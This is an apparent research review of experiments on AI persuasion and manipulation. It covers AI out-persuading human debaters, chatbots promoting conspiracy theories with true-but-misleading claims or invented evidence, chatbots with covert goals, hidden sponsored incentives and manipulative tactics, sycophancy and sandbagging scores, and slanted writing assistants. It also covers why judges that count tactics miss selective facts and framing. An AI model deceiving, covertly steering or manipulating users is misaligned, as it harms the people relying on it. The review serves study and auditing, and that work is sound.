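In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies for about 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

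The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the policies they expected to argue best. The debaters got three weeks' notice, pay for their research, a bonus for each conversation and a chance at a £1,000 prize. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

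| Persuader | Number of people | Preparation | Average change in opinion, compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, using the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
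| AI at human speed and length | – | – | About 10 |
| AI without limits | – | – | 13–14 |

No individual did better than the AI. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9 points. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

The coaching let debaters read the AI's instructions, practise against it and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness could easily be due to chance.

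### Speed and length

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To see whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, the researchers made it wait about as long as a debater and write about as little. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of less than two points.

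Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. Group averages conceal most of the variation between people, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The limits also changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But once the researchers took the number of claims into account, they no longer detected a difference in persuasion between humans and AI.

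In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people and models try to influence others' quiz answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to persuade, whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and the researchers suggested that this was because it expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments count against that explanation, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for such language didn't reduce its lead.

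The chat program may have exaggerated the difference in speed, because it stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could keep a file of prepared answers, which might narrow the gap. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a message from a friend might be more persuasive than one from a debater or a chatbot.

### From opinions to money

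In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more.

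A donation is better evidence than a rating, although giving away a small study bonus costs less than giving away wages. Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by up to 19.7 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. Supplying information helped change attitudes, but there was no evidence that it helped change behaviour.

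This seems to conflict with the donation experiment, where the AI was also instructed to give facts. But those facts were about what a donation would achieve, such as what a given sum pays for. People may need different information to act than to agree. For example, someone can accept 30 claims about child poverty without learning that giving a pound would make any difference.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

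If facts are what persuade people, true positions might have an advantage, because more facts should support them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checking.

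On average, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it, even though the truth was on the side against. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Very large changes were more common toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

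The damage was reversible, at least in the short run. Participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second chatbot that corrected the false claims, and in the first experiment their belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Outside a laboratory, though, few people learn right after a conversation that a chatbot has misled them.

In a third experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing for a conspiracy theory dropped to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at about 11. The drop came partly from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory as instructed, often because laying out the facts led it to argue against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was also less persuasive, about two-thirds as effective as before.

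The remaining effect shows that a chatbot can deceive people even when its claims are accurate. For example, it can truthfully describe an old government experiment on unwitting citizens and leave the listener to infer that another is under way. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with true statements "paltering." Fact-checking each claim separately will not catch it, because every claim is true.

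The fourth experiment allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. Claude was the most effective of the three and had the lowest share of false claims, at 41%, compared with 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. This suggests that developers can build a strong model that resists such instructions, and that the other three companies hadn't done so.

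Participants in this experiment also drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had little effect. With Claude and Grok, the share willing to post in favour rose by about 9 points, which could be chance, and with GPT-5.2 it fell. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they half believe. Nobody published these posts, so we don't know whether people would be as careful online.

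These results are compatible with the finding that telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive about British politics. Most political questions have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a chatbot gains little by inventing more. A false conspiracy theory has fewer true facts in its favour, so having to be accurate weakens the case for it more. Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

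### Why earlier studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. The AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Huang and Wang's earlier analysis of 121 experiments also found AI and humans about equal on most measures.

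The 2026 experiments differ from the earlier ones in ways that would favour AI. They used later models, live conversations and instructions to the AI to supply information. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies only up to May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons in their analysis used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message. A human with time to write can put as many facts into a 200-word message as a model can, so this format removes the speed advantage that appears to matter most.

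How much each difference contributes is less clear. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between conversations and single messages. Conversations showed a large advantage only when the analysis also accounted for the topic and the model, and that analysis could easily be misleading because it estimates six numbers from 12 results. The older studies' results also varied more than chance would explain, so "AI and humans are equally persuasive" was never a good summary of them. Even the newer results apply only to particular models and conditions.

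### Many facts and good reasons

The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments averaged 37 claims per conversation, so a chatbot that recites 40 statistics in favour of a car ban is only a slight exaggeration. Whether this is ordinary persuasion depends on how the claims affect the listener's thinking.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) treats these experiments as evidence of ordinary persuasion rather than manipulation. Some of the evidence supports this view. Participants could ask questions, disagree or leave after two exchanges. Facts worked better than appeals to values or emotions, and people said they had learned something.

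In the 2026 experiments, listeners were very bad at inspecting what they heard and took the persuader's accuracy on trust. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

They may also have put up less resistance than they would to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with people about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Changing someone's mind with a reason they could reject but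 don't bother to examine is a weak example of ordinary persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with people weighing reasons, while the third is a mental shortcut. Their data can't distinguish between them. Opinions formed by shortcuts usually fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' effect, which is some evidence against the third explanation. But so little of either effect remained that the comparison is not very informative.

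On balance, these conversations look more like a lawyer's speech than a discussion between friends, and listeners need to know that to judge the facts properly. The American, Canadian and Polish voters knew they were hearing advocacy, unlike someone who asks a chatbot for neutral advice and is given the same facts because of a covert goal.

The program that chose among 12 candidate replies is a harder case because it ranked them only by how much they would change the listener's mind. On Klenk's indifference account, that is manipulation even if every reply consists of facts. The method also made the open models' claims less accurate by 2.2 percentage points, as one might expect from a system that selects only for persuasiveness.

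### Paid attention and fading effects

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. Even among people who already use chatbots, few open one to argue about a policy for 14 minutes. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest, given that AI writes almost for free.

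The effects also shrink over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their later experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When participants from the donation experiment received another £1, earlier conversations with the AI or the canvassers made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

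Regular conversations might sustain a chatbot's persuasive effect or weaken it, since Schoenegger and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions while humans did not. In an election, opponents would also have chatbots, but these experiments mostly measured one side arguing alone.

Evidence that open persuasion works better on people of low status is limited. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. In the conspiracy experiments, people with more education were slightly harder to persuade, while race and age made no reliable difference.

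Who controls the chatbots may matter more for social hierarchy than differences between listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rich campaigns could buy the best models, and that the suppliers could decide which positions a model will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity that can't afford canvassers. The small open model that caught up with GPT-4o suggests that access to persuasive models need not be limited to rich campaigns. Access would help a charity less, though, if its opponents could pay for a thousand times as many conversations.

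## Manipulative tactics: how often chatbots use them and whether they work

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments mostly argued openly for a position. Other researchers have given chatbots hidden goals and tried to measure manipulation. They distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) from how much people change after talking to it (its efficacy). A chatbot with a hidden goal can be quite influential, but telling it to use manipulative tactics increases its influence less than one might expect. Raters often disagree about which sentences contain these tactics.

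### A covert goal, with and without tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine Google DeepMind experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then had at least five exchanges with a Gemini 3 Pro chatbot that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. Some chatbots had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent information, while others were also told to use manipulative tactics. A control group instead turned over information cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments measure how much more influence a chatbot had than one-sided cards.

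In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. Afterwards, participants could act on their views by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and by giving up or staking part of a real bonus. At the end, the researchers explained that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious.

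Participants who initially disagreed counted as having switched if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already agreed counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement, for example from 60 to 80.

| Share of participants who… | Information cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
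| **Policy:** switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

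The chatbots had the most influence in finance. The paper reports odds ratios, which can look larger than the changes they describe. For example, the odds of strengthening a financial preference were 4.8 times as high with the tactical chatbot as with the cards, but the share who did so was about three times as high.

In the policy domain, the chatbots also raised the share of people who signed a petition, from 34% with the cards to 39% with the goal alone and 40% with tactics. The small difference in donations could be due to chance.

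In health, the chatbot given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. The researchers suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics made it dull to talk to. Participants rated it 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.3 for the same kind of chatbot in policy. The health cards were also unusually convincing, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. The gap between finance and health therefore comes partly from the cards and doesn't necessarily mean people are harder to manipulate about their health.

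Results also differed by country. The experiments had 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. India differed reliably from the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the US and the UK differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, people in India were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act by signing a petition, asking for an adviser or giving up money. These comparisons combine the chatbot groups with the control group, so they show how readily people in each country changed their views or acted, not how much the chatbots influenced them. People in India also discussed different policies and had a different sum of money at stake.

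### Why tactics and influence came apart

The researchers had another language model check every chatbot reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It detected at least one in 8.8% of replies from chatbots given only a goal and in 30.3% of replies from those told to use tactics. Participants who talked to the second group of chatbots were not reliably more likely to change their views, sign or donate than those who talked to the first.

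One possible reason is that some tactics work and others backfire. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those in which the chatbot blamed some other group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media tended to produce more. But these are only correlations, and the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of tactics and outcomes they tested. A chatbot might also resort to guilt because someone is already refusing. To test the effect of guilt appeals, researchers would have to assign them at random while keeping the rest of the conversation as similar as possible.

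The count is also unreliable. The model that did the checking was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a deliberately difficult set. On a sample of these harder cases, experts and lay raters agreed no better than chance. Errors like these weaken any measured correlation between tactics and outcomes, even if the tactics work.

A bigger problem is that the eight tactics don't include selecting facts. The shop's chatbot that never mentioned the vacuum cleaner's battery would have scored zero. Every chatbot in these experiments argued for one side, so all of them could influence people by what they left out. Since facts seem to be what persuades people in open arguments, much of the influence here probably came from the selection of facts, which the researchers didn't count.

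Telling the chatbot to use tactics sometimes made it more persuasive on topics outside policy. In health, the share of people who switched sides rose from 41% to 55%. But the researchers hadn't tested their method for counting tactics on health conversations, so we don't know that tactics caused the difference. Participants also found this chatbot more knowledgeable and helpful than the one given only a goal, so the instructions may instead have worked by making the model less cautious.

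The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes ordinary persuasion. A participant who moved money to the steady fund may have had a good reason. It is more troubling that people who discussed policy with a chatbot that was covertly advocating a position rated it 3.7 out of 5 for balance and objectivity. When the chatbot used manipulative tactics, the rating fell only to 3.5.

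The researchers also simulated policy conversations in which the chatbot was told to help the user reach a decision. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was also told to use them. Gemini therefore uses some tactics without being told to, but it seems to do so mainly when someone has given it a side to argue for.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

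People who ask a chatbot for advice usually expect it to be on their side. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it isn't. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o. Participants could choose a topic such as money, careers or relationships.

Some of the chatbots had a harmful hidden incentive, for example to promote sponsored products, encourage overwork or extract personal details. Others had a beneficial one, such as suggesting cheaper options or encouraging rest, and a third group had none. The instructions for chatbots with a hidden incentive also included randomly chosen tactics, such as flattery and fear of missing out. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement related to the incentive.

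Chatbots with harmful incentives moved users' beliefs by about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction, while those with beneficial incentives had no detectable effect. Without an incentive, the average change was close to zero when the chatbot knew the user's profile and 3.5 points when it didn't. When the chatbot had an incentive, knowing the user's background and personality made no reliable difference, much as in the political experiments.

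Shen and colleagues suggest that bad advice changed participants' beliefs more than good advice did because many participants already agreed with the good advice. Someone who starts at 90 on the importance of rest can rise by only 10 points, while someone who starts at 30 on the benefits of overwork can rise by 70. The larger change therefore may not mean that people are more open to bad advice. A fairer test would compare people who started equally far from what each chatbot wanted them to believe.

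This experiment also combined hidden goals with tactics, so we can't tell which of them changed people's minds. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sabour and colleagues that separated the two in financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots with only a covert incentive moved people towards harmful options nearly as effectively as chatbots that also had explicit psychological strategies. That fits Google DeepMind's results for policy, although both studies could have missed small effects of tactics.

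When Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, beliefs moved by 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 in the original. Beliefs were therefore about equally unstable in both experiments. The figures don't show whether Gemini was as good at serving a harmful goal, because they count changes in either direction and include people whose chatbot had no incentive.

### A fundraiser with eight personalities

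A chatbot's manner could influence people even if particular tactics don't. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chatbot called Alex that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Alex had eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of the 360 participants chatted with one of them for three minutes, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

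Alex's personality had no reliable effect on donations. Pessimistic versions of Alex raised slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in what people gave.

Pessimism had a clearer effect on how people felt. It lowered their mood and made the chatbot seem less competent and less trustworthy. Because people who trusted Alex more also gave more, Genç and colleagues warn that a chatbot's personality could influence decisions indirectly, through trust. But participants rated their trust after deciding how much to give, so some may have rated Alex highly because they had just given it money. Influence through trust also fits poorly with the finding that the pessimistic chatbots raised at least as much money despite being trusted less.

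In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% recognised whether it was authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter noticed submissiveness in the optimistic versions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether an authoritative manner raises more money.

All eight versions of Alex also had instructions to make up realistic data and stories. The study compares eight styles of deceptive fundraising but has no honest Alex and no group that didn't talk to a chatbot, so it can't show whether the deception itself worked.

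### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Chatbots' ordinary replies may contain persuasive techniques, even though most chatbots have no secret instruction to raise money or sell a fund. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five chatbots and users played by language models. The conversations began with questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. Another model checked the chatbots' replies against a list of 40 techniques.

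Without instructions to persuade, the chatbots used at least one technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies. Of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts, 63% contained at least one.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique, found in 69% of the chatbots' replies, was an appeal to logic. Giving reasons is ordinary persuasion, and it is hard to answer a question about marketing without it. Poungpeth and colleagues themselves point out that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. And because the measure fits virtually every reply, it can't be used to identify the worrying ones.

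Humans appealed to negative emotions and personal experience more often than the chatbots. The chatbots offered encouragement in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% of replies overall. Encouragement seems appropriate for someone who is struggling, but it could do harm if a chatbot encourages a bad plan or replaces professional help.

When Poungpeth and colleagues told the chatbots to be persuasive, framing became 18 percentage points more common, and the share of replies encouraging users to think a question over fell from about 21% to under 4%. If a chatbot stops inviting people to reflect, its replies may therefore be meant to steer them, even if each sentence looks innocent. The study measured only what chatbots wrote to simulated users, so this would be worth testing on real ones.

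### Manipulating a simulated user

*CogManip* also uses simulated users but tests specifically for manipulation. Each of 13 models held 1,000 four-turn conversations with GPT-4o, which played a user whose profile included psychological weaknesses. The scenarios ranged from emotional support to shopping advice. An AI judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

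Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average scores above 30. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it is about as capable, which suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. Sycophantic feedback was among the most common strategies. In the 13,000 conversations, no model flatly denied a fact or kept repeating a denial.

When the judge gave higher manipulation scores, the simulated users tended to hold on less to their own judgement. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, the correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This seems to contradict Google DeepMind's finding that more tactics didn't reliably produce more change.

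The contradiction may come from the method. Averages hide most of the variation between conversations, and the same judge apparently scored both manipulation and resistance, so a conversation rated as sinister overall could get worse scores on both. Simulated users may also give in to emotional blackmail because people in stories often do. Models predict real people's reactions only moderately well. When Shen and colleagues gave four models the conversations from their experiment, the models' predictions explained 15% to 21% of the variation in how much participants' beliefs changed.

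Simulated conversations may also exaggerate how often models use manipulative tactics. Google DeepMind's researchers found about twice as many tactics in simulated conversations as in real ones, although they could give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read the replies. *CogManip* is therefore more useful for comparing models, or one model under different instructions, than for estimating how many people a chatbot would manipulate.

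When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.0 point and its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.4. Telling it to push users towards a particular outcome raised these scores by 0.4 and 0.7. Neither instruction much changed how well users resisted GPT-5.4.

The instruction to be objective also raised DeepSeek's scores for obfuscation and "strategic sandbagging", which roughly means pretending to be less capable than it is. The researchers think the model may just have been wording its answers more cautiously. If so, the judge was probably counting some ordinary caution as manipulation. Users also tended to be better at resisting in conversations with more sandbagging.

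### Labelling single sentences

A judge can seldom identify manipulation from wording alone and often needs facts from outside the conversation. For example, "Only two rooms left at this price" is false urgency only if the hotel has plenty of rooms. Google DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear likewise requires the speaker to exaggerate or invent a danger, so a judge has to know how serious the danger is.

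Sometimes the facts in a message don't show whether it is manipulative. Poungpeth and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. They label this social proof, a technique that relies on what other people do or experience. A chatbot could write the same sentence to make the student feel less alone, or to suggest that the problem is too common to need treatment.

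This may be why people find the labels hard to apply. Two trained raters in Shen and colleagues' study chose the same tactic for only 55% of the individual replies they checked. Their agreement score was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.80 when they judged how strongly a chatbot pursued a hidden incentive over a whole conversation. The 0.80 comes from only 17 conversations, but the difference makes sense because five recommendations of a sponsored product in a row are much stronger evidence of a hidden incentive than one.

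Labels are still useful for identifying threats, which are usually recognisable on their own. They can also show the effect of an instruction if the same judge checks the same model with and without it, since many of the judge's mistakes will affect both counts. The rise from 8.8% to 30.3% in Google DeepMind's experiments is good evidence that Gemini followed its instructions, although neither figure is a precise count of manipulation. A company's claim that its chatbot manipulates users in only 2% of replies would be much weaker evidence, and software that flags single sentences for users has the same problem.

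A judge can do better with more information. In *CogManip*, the judge also read the reasoning that the models wrote before each reply, which was hidden from the simulated user. This reasoning can reveal why a model chose its words, if it is complete and accurate. Seeing the hidden instruction and the facts that a chatbot left out would also help.

Outside auditors rarely have any of this for a commercial chatbot, but they can ask it the same kind of question many times. If 100 customers with different needs ask a shop's assistant to recommend a vacuum cleaner and it tells 95 of them that the house brand would suit them best, that pattern is better evidence of steering than any single sentence it wrote.

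## Experiments on influence that people do not notice

People have less reason to wonder whether software is biased when it finishes a sentence for them, explains an unfamiliar term or summarises search results than when they discuss a policy with a chatbot. Experiments on this kind of help test whether people adopt what a model writes, since its biases could hardly spread if they didn't. People have adopted opinions, styles and single words from AI helpers, mostly without noticing. But the opinions came from helpers that researchers had deliberately slanted, and a large experiment found no such effect from chatbots' own political leanings.

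### Opinions from a writing assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to answer a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which displayed a continuation in grey whenever they paused. For one group, the researchers gave the model hidden instructions to explain why social media is good, and for another, why it is bad. In early trials, the model tended to agree with writers who argued firmly against its assigned view, so the researchers added another instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

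People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey taken after writing, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant moved the survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations.

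The participants, who were paid, wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, which suggests that they were not simply pressing the tab key to finish sooner. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's side, though less than those who rushed.

Few participants noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those whose views the suggestions supported thought they were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views they opposed. These figures are approximate because participants were asked about their earlier views only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced their answers slightly.

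*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with AI suggestions that favoured it. Those who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so the arguments can't account for the whole effect.

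About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and the shift appeared among them too. Reading suggestions may therefore be enough to change people's views. This conclusion is tentative, since people who refuse every suggestion may have held different views from the other participants at the start.

The other experiment dealt with this problem by measuring opinions weeks beforehand. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, and the control group didn't move. Most people again called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

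Warnings can make open persuasion less effective. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot argued people out of misconceptions, but it was 23% to 28% less persuasive when they were told beforehand that it was politically biased. People who distrust a chatbot can discount its argument, but writers who distrust an assistant still read its suggestions mid-sentence and may then infer their own opinion from what they end up writing. Williams-Ceci lists this inference as one possible explanation for the shift in writers' opinions. Another is that the suggestions make one side's points come to mind more easily, which would also explain the shift among people who accepted no suggestions. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

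People do seem able to recognise bias when their only task is to judge sentences. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) asked people to rate statements about men and women based on Google's autocomplete. They agreed more with the unbiased statements, and mentioning that AI might have written the statements did not significantly change their ratings.

### Chatbots that lean without arguing

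In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot for two tasks without knowing that it might have liberal or conservative instructions. In one task, they learned about obscure political topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most people treated the chatbot as a search engine, and 81% of first messages asked what the topic was. In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services and asked the chatbot for feedback.

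On average, Democrats who used a conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used a liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Nearly half of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget, so some of this influence came from advice they had requested.

On the obscure topics, the slanted chatbots had a reliable effect in five of eight comparisons. Republicans didn't become more favourable to conservative ideas after talking to a conservative chatbot, perhaps because their support was already high. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on liberal topics because the neutral one also made members of both parties more favourable to them. The neutral chatbot may have had a slant of its own, or a plain explanation may have been enough to make these policies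 sound sensible.

Of the participants with a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised the bias, and their responses shifted about as much as those of participants who didn't. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Fisher and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the slanted and neutral chatbots. The chatbots differed in how they framed the issues. For example, the conservative one talked about "the safety of our citizens" and the liberal one about a more equitable society. A monitor that counted manipulative tactics would not have detected this difference in framing.

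All these assistants were biased because someone had instructed them to be. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether a chatbot's own leanings have the same effect. When models answered survey questions as if they were American voters, every model leaned Democratic overall, although many took conservative positions on particular issues. The researchers then picked the models that leaned furthest left or right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and had 1,523 Americans discuss proposals on these issues with them for three minutes at a time. They instructed some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

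The unsteered models had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and its margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Steering the models raised the effect by 10.6 points. The models moved people by 3.5 points on average across all conversations, but the steered conversations account for that effect.

This null result is a good reason not to treat bias in an audit as proof of influence. A model may show bias when it has to answer "support" or "oppose" but show very little in conversation. When Aldahoul and colleagues put real users' political questions to five newer models, a panel of AI judges classed between 64% and 80% of each model's replies as neutral. But a three-minute conversation is a weak test of the effect that years of using the same chatbot might have. However, longer exposure does not necessarily have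 a large effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that covert argument over eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

### Summaries above the search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and the control pages had no summary. Attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction of the summary.

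The effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported were less consistent. Summaries of harms shifted both by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on either. The abstract reports an influence on all three outcomes because the paper's main test combines the two kinds of summary. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes, but this increase was reliable only for summaries of harms. Summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew less about the issue or trusted AI more.

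Because the control pages had no summary, the experiment can't show that AI matters here. A one-sided paragraph by a journalist in the same place might have worked just as well.

The researchers in this experiment slanted the summaries on purpose, and evidence on ordinary summaries is mixed. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing than summaries by people, especially on science and public health. But *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that these browsers' summaries reduce political bias. Both findings could be right, since a summary can stress one aspect of a story and still be less partisan than the original article.

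### Indian writers and American style

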